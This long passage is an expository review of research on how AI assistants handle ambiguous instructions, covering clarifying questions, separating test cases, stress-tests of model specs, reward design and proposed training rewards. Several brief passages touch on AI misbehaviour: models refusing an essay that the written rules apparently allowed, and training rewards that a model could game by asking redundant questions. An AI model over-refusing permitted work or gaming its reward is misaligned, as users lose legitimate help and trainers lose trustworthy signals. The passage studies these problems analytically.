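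This measures agreement rather than accuracy, since both methods can make the same mistake. All 24 disagreements came from three tasks, and the recorded case was at fault in two of them. One was the task with the unrelated bug (see "Finding a second plausible reading"), where the check rejected ten correct programs. In the other, the recorded decision was to report an error for negative numbers, and four programs passed only because they happened to crash on the input. A single case can therefore give the right verdict for the wrong reason, as "keep Tuesday's meeting" can.

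Mitsui also tested the records as instructions, on 21 combinations of task and model where the model would otherwise have chosen the other reading. All 210 programs gave the recorded result for the recorded input, including the half written with eleven unrelated rules in the prompt. But the records contained the answer to the exact case Mitsui used for scoring. A fairer test used a different input that raised the same question.

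| What the model was given | Combinations that followed the decision on a new input |
|---|---|
| A general rule in words | 18 of 19 |
| The recorded case | 19 of 19 |
| A rule in words that stated its scope | 19 of 19 |

The recorded case had no advantage over a rule that specified when it applied. Because the general rule also had little room for improvement, 19 combinations are too few to show that cases and well-written rules work equally well. The results do suggest that an assistant loses little by remembering "keep any meeting that includes at least one colleague" instead of Tuesday's meeting, if it only needs the memory as an instruction. The case is still useful as a test because the assistant can run it.

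Models failed to follow rules stated in words only because the rules didn't specify which cases they covered. For example, one rule required an error for "invalid input". For a function that compares two lists, one model usually treated lists of different lengths as valid and returned an ordinary result.

The same rule could also override another decision. The user's recorded choice was that a function for computing octagonal numbers should accept decimals, so that 3.5 gives 29.75. With only the decimal rule in the prompt, both models accepted decimals. With all twelve rules, both treated decimals as invalid input and reported an error. When Mitsui asked the models which rules conflicted with the decimal rule, neither identified the right one in five attempts, but running the recorded case revealed the problem immediately.

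This is a good argument for keeping cases, but it rests on one pair of rules that damaged two decisions. Mitsui tried to create more conflicts, partly by writing rules that deliberately opposed the recorded decisions, and rarely succeeded. The tasks were independent functions, and conflicts may be more common when many decisions affect the same program or calendar. Mitsui also gave the model the relevant record each time, so the study didn't test whether an assistant can recognise that a new request raises an old question. It also didn't test how an assistant should update a record when the person changes their mind.

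Suppose the calendar assistant has stored Tuesday's meeting with the answer "keep", and in March the user adds, "Don't book any visitors while the lift is broken." The assistant updates its filter, runs it on the stored meeting and finds that the filter would now cancel the meeting. The assistant may have misapplied a rule about new bookings to existing ones, or the user may want those meetings cancelled. The assistant can't tell which from the failed check, but it can ask the user about Tuesday's meeting before cancelling anything.

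## Instructions that cannot be run as programs

The calendar assistant can run its filters on Tuesday's meeting and see that one cancels it and the other keeps it. Most requests can't be checked this way. Suppose the user adds a standing rule, "Only interrupt me for urgent emails." On one reading, an email is urgent if the sender needs an answer today. On another, it is urgent if something bad will happen unless the user acts. An email from a colleague who is collecting lunch orders until noon is urgent only on the first reading, because it has a deadline but little depends on it. No simple filter can determine whether an email is urgent in either sense, so the assistant needs another way to check that the readings lead to different results. The same is true of requests to write a friendlier letter or give advice.

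### Substitutes for running a program

The most direct substitute for running both readings is to write a draft for each. If a landlord wants a friendlier letter to a tenant who owes rent, the assistant can write one version with softer wording and another that also offers more time to pay. But two drafts by a language model usually differ in many ways at once. If the second draft also has a better opening, the landlord may choose it for that reason, and the assistant will wrongly conclude that the tenant should get more time. It is safer to write one draft and change only the sentences that the second reading affects. The two drafts can also turn out practically the same, and then the assistant doesn't need to ask which reading the landlord meant.

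The assistant can also write out both definitions of "urgent", have a model apply each one to the lunch email, and compare the verdicts. The model replaces the program but is less reliable, because it has to fill in whatever the definition leaves open. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using lists of principles that language models had inferred from people's choices between pairs of AI responses. They applied each list in two ways, by giving the whole list to a model and by counting a separate vote for each principle. The two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time, when coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. Different models applying the same principle agreed on 73% of their votes, compared with 81% for votes from the same model.

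When definitions of "urgent" give different verdicts, the difference may therefore be noise. The assistant can reduce this risk as CONTRA does with programs, by applying each definition several times and keeping the case only if the verdicts are stable for each definition and differ between definitions. Repetition doesn't help if the model misunderstands a definition the same way every time.

A third substitute is to show the case to several judges without telling them about the two readings. If they disagree, the instruction may not settle the case. This is Gause and Weinberg's ambiguity poll with models instead of people. As with sampled programs, judges may disagree because some are less capable, or agree because they share a bias. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues had five models judge whether AI responses followed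 various rules. When a narrow and a broad reading of a rule gave opposite verdicts, all five models tended to side with the broad one, so a panel like that will miss some ambiguities.

None of these methods helps if the request is clear but the facts are not. For example, someone may ask why their supervisor was cold in two recent meetings. Asking the user which explanation is right wouldn't help, because the user doesn't know either. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) sent 24 questions of this kind to three models in March 2025, and only 9 of the 72 replies left the explanation open, though current models may do better.

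### Edge cases, yes-or-no questions and open questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of questions for such tasks. Its method is called GATE, short for generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 questioned each participant for up to five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. The participant then judged a set of new examples, and GPT-4 used the conversation to predict those judgements. GPT-4's score depended on how much probability it gave to the participant's judgements and how quickly that probability rose during the conversation.

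Each of the study's 388 participants used one method. Of these, 241 answered questions generated by GPT-4 (about 80 people per question type), 86 wrote a description of what they wanted, and 61 labelled existing articles.

| Type of question | Example | Accuracy | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge case | Should the system accept "user_name-123@example.org"? | Better than asking nothing in all three domains, and the only type with a significant gain on email addresses | Generally lower than writing a description |
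| Yes-or-no question | Do you enjoy reading about health and wellness? | Better than a written description in all three domains, though not significantly for the bread question | Generally lower than writing a description |
| Open question | What are your hobbies, and why do you enjoy them? | The clearest improvement over labelling existing articles | No higher than writing a description |

No type of question was best at everything. Edge cases probably suit email addresses because the rules involve details few people think of unprompted, such as plus signs and subdomains. For reading habits, one answer to an open question can cover many articles.

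The categories also overlap. One of GPT-4's yes-or-no questions, whether it is ethical to steal bread to feed a starving child, is already a concrete case. GPT-4 also didn't write its edge cases to separate two particular readings, so the study doesn't compare separating cases with described choices. But its participants answered according to their own preferences, unlike those in the PICK and TiCoder studies.

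The people who wrote descriptions provide better evidence for showing cases. Those who described their reading interests rated how well they had covered them at an average of 5.3 out of 7 at first, and 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For the bread question, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted "user@domain.edu". On email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's descriptions than with no information, though Li and colleagues note that this could be chance.

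### Words such as "original"

Some descriptions have so many readings that comparing two readings hardly helps. A teacher who wants "original" essays might mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unexpected structure. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) call such qualities *soft attributes* and define a description's softness as how far it allows several valid interpretations.

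The first experiment tested whether people recognise softness. Sixty-two participants each explained how they would interpret or measure ten descriptions of essays, then rated the softness of ten others. Descriptions with more distinct interpretations got higher softness ratings (a correlation of 0.73). Two researchers also grouped the explanations by meaning. They usually found a similar number of groups but often disagreed about which explanations belonged together. Noticing that a description is open to interpretation seems easier than saying exactly what the interpretations are.

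Their tool, Attrify, estimates softness automatically. A language model writes ten ways to judge an essay by the description, and the software calculates how many are effectively different, from 1 if all ten mean the same to 10 if they have nothing in common. It converts this number into a score from 0 to 100. At 65 or above, Attrify asks for clarification. Below 65, it writes Python functions that measure the quality, and the user accepts or rejects them. If the score is still above 30, it asks for more clarification.

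In a study by Holter and colleagues, 32 people spent 15 minutes with Attrify and 15 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant that wrote functions at every step. The study found no significant difference in how well people felt they could express what they meant. When asked which tool they would use again, 12 chose Attrify, 16 chose the other assistant and 4 had no preference.

Clarification also often failed to make descriptions more precise by Attrify's own measure, the softness score. From one answer to the next, the score rose 85 times, fell 89 times and stayed the same 10 times. When one participant who wanted strong reasoning added requirements for empirical evidence, peer-reviewed sources and a synthesis of the findings, the score rose from 39 to 62, perhaps because each new requirement can be read in several ways. Another participant complained that they kept being asked whether an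 essay should be ambiguous or tie up all its loose ends, which they didn't care about.

Turning a description into a program doesn't solve the problem. Of the functions people built with the two tools, 63% relied on fixed lists of words, and 38% gave a score of zero to more than half of a sample of essays. Two such functions may score an essay differently without representing two readings that the teacher would recognise. Attrify also asked its questions in words, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if the teacher had been given two essays that rank differently under two readings of "original" and asked which one was more original.

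### Asking as a decision under uncertainty

An assistant that can't list every reading still has to decide after each answer whether to ask another question or start work. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made without seeing the whole situation. The assistant sees only the conversation, not what the user wants or how far the user has worked it out. At each turn it can send another message or commit to a task.

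In one test, a simulated user who wants a toy excavator starts with "I need something to keep him busy". After each turn, the software prompts the model in a separate conversation to rank 15 possible products. This records the model's current guess without revealing the options to the user. Similar tests covered office work and programming, each with 15 possible tasks.

Fourteen models ranked the intended task first in 22% of shopping tests, 28% of office tests and 32% of programming tests, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Some models asked almost nothing, such as GPT-5.4, which committed after one or two turns. Dai and colleagues ran the models with little or no reasoning, and newer models have since come out, so current assistants may score higher.

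They also had 50 people play the assistant in a smaller shopping test, with five products and a more specific opening request. People identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. The difference between people and the best model could be due to chance. But when models read the people's conversations, the median model identified the right product 49.5% of the time. The models could evidently interpret good answers, but their own questions hadn't produced them.

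The simulated user knows from the start which product is right. A parent who only wants to keep a child busy may be happy with several of the 15 toys, and the test would count all but one as mistakes. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't capture real indecision or changing preferences.

### Rules written for AI systems

Companies also give their AI models written instructions about how to behave. These rules can be as ambiguous as a user's request, but a user can't say what the company meant. The cases have to go to the rule's author, preferably before the company releases the model. A rule may apply to millions of conversations, so its author can reasonably spend an hour on a case that wouldn't be worth a minute of the calendar user's time.

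Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found such cases by looking for conflicts between values. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that made it hard to respect both values, then wrote variants in which the user clearly favours one side. In one example, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without any caveats, that a move to cloud computing will cut costs by 50%. The whole process produced more than 410,000 requests.

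Twelve models from four companies answered them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) for both values, and scored every answer on both scales. The disagreement about a request is the larger of the two standard deviations:

D = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2).

To test whether disagreement indicates problems in the rules, Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's Model Spec. In the table, an answer fails if most judges found that it broke the rules or that compliance was unclear.

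| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one OpenAI model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Requests with high disagreement among the 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Requests with high disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is more revealing. Varied answers are more likely to include a bad one even if the rules are perfect, but if five models respond very differently and the judges reject all five answers, perhaps no answer could satisfy the rules. Zhang and colleagues read examples and found rules that conflict. When a request could serve either research or harm, answering it may break a safety rule, while refusing may break the rule to assume good intentions. They also found gaps in the rules. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build weapons for self-defence, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect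 themselves. The judges accepted both kinds of answer, so the rules didn't establish which was better.

High disagreement can only suggest which cases to read first, since all five models failed on about 5% of even the most promising group. Searching for disagreement also misses some problems. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec allowed a comparable one-sided document for a tobacco company. Because the models all refused, comparing their answers didn't reveal the conflict. OpenAI has since rewritten the Model Spec, so these particular problems may be gone.

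Any two of the judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, and some of their disagreements would make good questions for the author. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided one. One judge approved because the curriculum contained nothing false. Another objected that leaving out established science violates the requirement of factual accuracy. OpenAI could settle this by deciding whether that answer is acceptable.

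He and colleagues looked for ambiguity in one rule at a time. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for Claude and asked the five models whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts, which is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they split evenly between two verdicts.

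They then tried to rewrite the five rules that caused the most disagreement in a similar test. One model judged each conversation 12 times, each time following a different principle of legal interpretation, such as sticking to the exact wording or considering the rule's purpose. Another model saw three conversations with high disagreement, wrote ten new versions of the rule and kept the one with the lowest entropy. It repeated this until the improvement was negligible. A second method trained the rewriting model to reduce disagreement without changing much of the text.

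| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and other rights | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" | not contain anything that "violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
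| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These figures come from 5,000 conversations that the rewriting model hadn't seen. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the versions in the table.

The first revision does seem to change the meaning, though. A soup recipe clearly follows the new rule because it doesn't promote torture, but a strict judge could find that it breaks the old rule because it doesn't oppose torture either. The judges may agree more because the new rule no longer asks for active opposition, which someone could have wanted in a conversation about a historical massacre. The software dropped that requirement without anyone's input, just as Hall and Eiers' model rewrote requirements for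 a dialysis machine until its translations matched. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule means what its author intended. A better use of the same disagreements would be to show the author the conversation about the massacre with two replies, one that condemns the massacre and one that only describes it, and ask whether both are acceptable. Neither group of researchers tested whether authors write better rules after seeing such cases.

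### Goals given as rewards

Engineers often give a robot its goal as a *reward function*, a formula that scores its behaviour. The robot can calculate the score exactly, but the engineer may have chosen the formula with only ordinary situations in mind. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit several people unless the driver diverts it towards one. One reward function minimizes deaths, and another forbids actively harming anyone. Both recommend the same action if one track is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people. They recommend different actions only in the rare situation where there are people on both tracks and the train is heading towards the larger group.

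Their method, ReQueST, invents such situations. It first learns from recorded behaviour what can happen in an environment. It then constructs hypothetical sequences of events, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and one kind of sequence is chosen to make their predictions differ as much as possible. Others show behaviour that the networks rate very highly, which can expose mistakes a robot would exploit, or very poorly, or that is unlike anything the user has labelled. ReQueST looks for the sequence τ with the highest value of

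J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful the sequence is for one of these purposes and p how likely it is to occur. If λ is 0, the sequence may make no sense to the user. If λ is too high, ReQueST shows only ordinary behaviour.

In a simulated navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. But software simulated the users, so the results don't show whether people would understand the sequences or label them correctly.

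He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, show the designer a whole environment instead. The designer first writes a reward function for a self-driving car that has to change lanes. The software then looks for a traffic situation that should reveal the most about what the designer wants, and the designer revises the function so that the car also behaves well there. In tests with simulated designers, this improved the car's behaviour in new situations faster than other ways of choosing environments.

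He and Dragan's method assumes that a reward function is good evidence of what the designer wants in the environments the designer considered, and weak evidence elsewhere. This assumption also suits written instructions. If the calendar user was picturing client calls, the instruction is good evidence of what the user wants for client calls and weak evidence of what the user wants for Tuesday's mixed meeting.

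### Whether hypothetical answers match real choices

Someone may judge an imagined case differently from a real one. A user can easily say at nine in the morning that a lunch order isn't worth an interruption, but may be annoyed at one o'clock when everyone else is eating. A short description also leaves out details that would matter in the real case, and its wording can influence the answer.

The studies here provide little evidence of how often this happens, because none of them followed people to a real decision. In GATE, the participant who accepted a ".edu" address contradicted a general rule they had written earlier, which is a reason to ask about cases instead of rules. But the address was invented, and the answer didn't affect anyone's account. Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's preferences. For each test example, about the same share of people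 said yes whether they had answered GPT-4's questions or written a description. This suggests that the questions didn't push people in one direction, though individual changes may have cancelled out.

The objection is weakest when the case is real. Tuesday's meeting is in the calendar, and the assistant will carry out the user's answer. To check the rule about urgent emails, the assistant can use last week's messages, since the user knows what happened after each one. People who write rules for AI can also use real conversations, as He and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues' invented dilemmas cover more conflicts, but rule writers may answer less reliably about situations no user has brought up.

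For dangerous situations, hypothetical cases may be the only acceptable ones. A designer can't wait for a car to crash before deciding how it should behave. A choice made in the moment also isn't always a better guide to what someone wants than their answer about a hypothetical case. A user who reads every gossipy email as soon as it arrives may still have good reasons to ask the assistant to hold such emails until the evening.

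When a mistake would do little harm, the assistant can treat the user's answer about a hypothetical case as provisional and check it the first time a real case comes up. If the user has said lunch orders can wait, the assistant could hold the next one until shortly before the deadline and then ask, "Lunch orders close in ten minutes. Do you still want me to keep these until later?"

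## Training a model to ask this way

Most of the tools described so far put software around a model to find cases and decide when to ask. A model could also learn these habits in training, so that it asks about Tuesday's meeting without that software. But the most common kind of training may teach it not to ask.

### Why ratings can discourage questions

Companies often train assistants on the preferences of raters, who read a conversation and pick the best of several possible next replies. Training then makes the model write more replies like the one they picked. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this may discourage questions, because raters may favour a complete answer even when it assumes too much. Suppose a rater has to choose between "Done, I cancelled seven meetings" and "Tuesday's meeting is with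 two colleagues and a client. Should I cancel it?" The first reply looks finished, but the rater doesn't see the user rebooking Tuesday's meeting, or what the assistant would have done with an answer to its question.

Zhang and colleagues present this as speculation, but it fits earlier research, cited in *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), that linked preference training to fewer follow-up questions. The preference models that companies use to predict raters' choices also add their own biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that these models often pick a broad, vague answer where people prefer a specific one. A vague reply that covers every possibility could therefore score higher than a short question about one meeting.

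### Scoring a question by what happens next

Zhang and colleagues address this by judging the model's response only after the conversation has continued. They used factual questions to which several people had given different answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. For each possible clarifying question, each simulated user replies and the model then gives a final answer. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score is the share of users who wanted that answer. The direct answer is preferred in a tie, which favors answering without a question when all users want the same thing.

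If three of four users who gave the calendar instruction wanted reading A, following A without asking would score 3/4. A question that led to the right result for all four would score 4/4, so training would favour asking. If all four wanted A, both approaches would score 4/4 and training would favour acting without asking.

The table compares this method with a preference model trained on 3.8 million ratings of single replies. Each method picked the better of two clarifying questions, and the base model learned from those choices. The F1 scores measure how well the final answers match the expected ones.

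| Base model | Answers without asking | Learned from ratings of single replies | Learned from later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma (7B) | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The models in the last two columns always ask, so the comparison shows that later results identify useful questions better than ratings do, but not that ratings make models ask less. Deciding when to ask was harder. When Llama 2 could either ask or answer, it asked 56% of the time. Its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% expected from asking at random at the same rate.

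Asking also helped on unambiguous questions, where it raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user knew the expected answer and hinted at it in some replies, although the software discarded replies that contained the answer itself.

STaR-GATE is one of two other methods from 2024 that also simulate the rest of the conversation. One model questions another, which plays a person with a given background. STaR-GATE runs ten conversations per task, keeps the one that makes an ideal reply most likely, and trains the questioner on it. After two rounds of training, the questioner's replies were preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks. Andukuri and colleagues warn that a model trained only to ask good questions may lose the ability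 to answer and instead keep asking questions indefinitely, so they also train it on its own final replies.

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a model on pairs of replies, one that asks a question and one that answers, with the right one marked in the data. If the model chooses correctly between asking and answering, software simulates the rest of the conversation and checks the result. After training on 50 conversations about financial tables, the model scored an F1 of 57.2 on answers that followed a question, compared with 43.5 for a model trained only to imitate the same conversations.

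But training doesn't always work. In *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), models questioned suspects, solved puzzles and guessed four-digit numbers. Training rewarded questions that brought the model closer to the solution. Models trained by imitation never guessed a number correctly, and models trained on preferences did worse than untrained ones in two of the three games.

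### CIGAsk

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, separate the two skills by rewarding each one directly. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a model to answer questions that may be ambiguous, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can ask up to three questions before it answers. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the year the user means.

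The model earns a reward for its final answer, based on how many words or numbers it shares with the right one. It also earns a reward for each question, called the *counterfactual information gain*:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without the reply).

A copy of the model that stays fixed during training supplies both probabilities. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 when it sees only the table and the question. If the model asks which period the user means and the user replies "As of December 31, 2019", the probability might rise to 0.9. The gain is log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81, using natural logarithms. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user repeats the request, the probability stays at 0.4 and the gain is zero. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by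 0.3, so the question about the period earns about 0.24.

Unlike ordinary information gain, CIGAsk's version requires the user's reply and the right answer, so it works only during training.

The gain can reward only questions that the model asks, so Li and colleagues add a bonus for deciding correctly when to ask.

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
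| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

They call the bonus asymmetric because a model earns nothing for not asking about a clear request. Training compares five attempts at the same request, so only the difference within each row matters. The difference is 0.6 for ambiguous requests and 0.3 for clear ones, so the bonus encourages needed questions twice as strongly as it discourages unneeded ones.

The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn to see what it contributed.

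| Version | F1, all answers | F1, answers after asking | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without the gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Gain from the changing model | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

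The bonus mainly affects how often the model asks, and the gain affects how useful its questions are. Without the bonus, questions also failed about twice as often, for instance because the model answered its own question before the user could. In a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, removing the gain left the number of questions about the same but reduced F1 after asking almost to zero. As the last row shows, the copy has to be frozen because if the model in training supplies the probabilities, the reward for the same question drifts as the model changes.

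Li and colleagues ran each version only once, and one result suggests that chance affected the scores. They also tried bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5, and both gave an F1 of about 0.70, lower than with no bonus. There is no obvious reason why a small bonus would be worse than none when a medium one is much better.

The model also asked about 26% of clear requests, and only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. In 1,000 requests, it would therefore ask about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. The same training worked much better in this respect on Gemma-2-9B, which asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, with an F1 of 0.774.

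The simulated user's instructions may also explain part of the result. They tell GPT-4o to answer only the point in question, in under 20 words, and to push back on vague questions. When CIGAsk asks "Can you provide more details?", GPT-4o replies "What specifically do you need?", whereas a real user might well have mentioned the year. CIGAsk learns to ask specific questions partly because vague ones go unanswered in training.

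Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user is cooperative and accurate, that they tested only small models and English text, and that training requires a label showing whether each request is ambiguous. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) replaces human labels by having several models answer each request. If the answers differ enough in meaning, the software marks the request as ambiguous. When this conflicts with a separate judgement of whether information is missing, another model decides. But the models may all make the same assumption, and training could then teach the assistant not to ask in cases where it has missed a reading.

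### Questions that users can answer

CIGAsk's simulated user always has the answer, but people often don't. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask about incomplete software bug reports. A user can usually send a screenshot of the faulty output, but probably can't explain what order the program's internal components run in.

CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores:

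- *Non-redundancy* is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
- *Diversity* is the share of questions that aren't near-copies of others, including those asked about different reports.
- *Answerability* is the share of questions whose answers appear in the original, complete report.
- *Relevance* is higher for the kinds of information that did most to predict whether a coding agent fixed the bug, especially error messages.

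The order matters because some scores are easy to exploit. If a report says that a build failed with exit code 1, the model could earn the answerability score by asking for the exit code, which the report already gives. A set of questions therefore has to pass the first two checks before it can earn any score for answerability or relevance.

On 250 reports, a coding agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs without clarification and 41.6% with the complete report. It fixed 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of only three bugs, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the answerability score from training, the agent fixed only 24.4%. They attribute this to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's context, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, which seems too little to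 explain the drop.

They didn't reward the final result because running a coding agent for every set of questions would have taken too much computation. This is less of a problem for the calendar, where checking the result means comparing two lists of meetings.

### A proposal for training on separating cases

None of these methods rewards a model for showing a person a case on which two readings differ. The closest precedent is *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A model receives a programming problem and two programs, and writes code that generates an input for them. Its reward is 1 if the programs' outputs differ, 0 if they match and −1 if the input breaks the problem's rules. As training progressed, the model more often found inputs that made the outputs differ, and it produced fewer invalid inputs. But software used those inputs to choose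 among programs, so no person had to understand them.

What follows is a proposal that combines this reward with the others, and no published study appears to have tested it. The trainer would build requests that have two known readings, each with its own program, and choose one as the intended reading. The model would see only the request and the data. Its reward, with illustrative figures, would be:

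- +1 if the final result matches the intended reading, and −1 if it doesn't
- −0.1 for each question
- +0.05 for the first question about a case on which the two readings differ
- −0.3 for asking anything when the request is clear

The reward for a separating case has to be smaller than the penalty for asking a question. If the reward were 0.2 and the penalty 0.1, the model would gain 0.1 by asking about a separating case and ignoring the reply, so it would ask even when it was 99% sure. Giving the reward only once also stops the model from showing the user one mixed meeting after another.

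The training data should include two kinds of clear requests. Some would use wording with only one reading, such as "Cancel every meeting that includes anyone from outside the company". Others would keep the ambiguous wording but come with a calendar where no meeting mixes colleagues and outsiders, so both readings cancel the same meetings. Without the second kind, the model could learn to ask whenever it sees "people outside the company", instead of checking the calendar first.

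Because the trainer knows both readings, nobody has to label requests as ambiguous, and software can write example conversations that include the right question. Training could start by imitating these. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shop experiment, a model trained to imitate a program that always made the best choice earned 0.938 points, and two standard reinforcement learning methods that started from that model didn't improve on it. But imitation alone treats an unneeded question and a wrong answer as equally bad, so the model would still need the rewards to learn the penalty for asking a question.

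### One episode on the calendar

An episode could run as follows:

1. The software draws up a week with six client calls and Tuesday's mixed meeting. It runs both filters and confirms that they differ only on Tuesday.
2. It picks the intended reading at random, with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B.
3. The model receives the instruction, opens the calendar and either acts or asks. If it asks about a meeting, it also identifies that meeting in a form the software can read.
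4. The software runs both filters on that meeting to determine whether the case earns the reward.
5. The simulated user answers according to the intended reading, with occasional mistakes.
6. The model cancels some meetings, and the software compares them with the list for the intended reading.

The table shows what the model would earn. In the second and third rows, it learns nothing useful and then follows A.

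| What the model does | User wants A | User wants B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows A without asking | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| Asks what "outside the company" means and hears "clients and suppliers, mostly" | 0.90 | −1.10 | 0.30 |
| Asks about Monday's call with one client | 0.90 | −1.10 | 0.30 |
| Asks about Tuesday and follows an answer that is always right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Asks about Tuesday and follows an answer that is right 90% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
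| Asks about Tuesday and follows an answer that is right 64% of the time | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

When a request could mean A or B and the user wants A, a model that guesses A gets more reward than one that asks even the best question. If training compares only attempts that share an intended reading, as CIGAsk does, most comparisons would favour guessing. The trainer should compare attempts across both intended readings, so that the reward lost by guessing A when the user wants B also counts.

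### How the training could go wrong

A case can separate two readings and still confuse people. Suppose a consultant joins a forty-person staff meeting for its last five minutes. The two filters disagree about that meeting, so it earns the same reward as Tuesday's, but a user would have to think much harder about it. Ma and colleagues' training would make this problem worse, because it favours pairs of programs that differ on only a few inputs, and those inputs are often strange. For an assistant, the trainer should mostly use readings that differ on ordinary cases, and deduct points for long or unusual cases. It would help even more to have people answer a sample of the model's questions and make the simulated user err as often as they do on similar cases. A simulated user that just runs the filter never errs, so training with it would not teach the model to prefer Tuesday's meeting.

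Simulated users are also generally easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same customer service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulators were least realistic when playing speakers of Indian English and African American English. Even so, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers who train assistants with simulated users mostly use models told to play a user.

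As the table shows, a model trained with perfect answers could learn that asking about Tuesday is worth 0.95 points. With real users it may be worth only 0.23, which is less than guessing. CIGAsk provides some evidence that a model adjusts to the answers it gets. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much weaker model, which gave the right answer in only one of eight cases they checked, CIGAsk learned to ask about just 46.2% of ambiguous requests. The simulated user should therefore make realistic mistakes. It should also sometimes be unsure, or want something that fits neither reading, such as keeping the meeting without the client. An undecided user is harder to simulate because there is no intended reading to score the result against.

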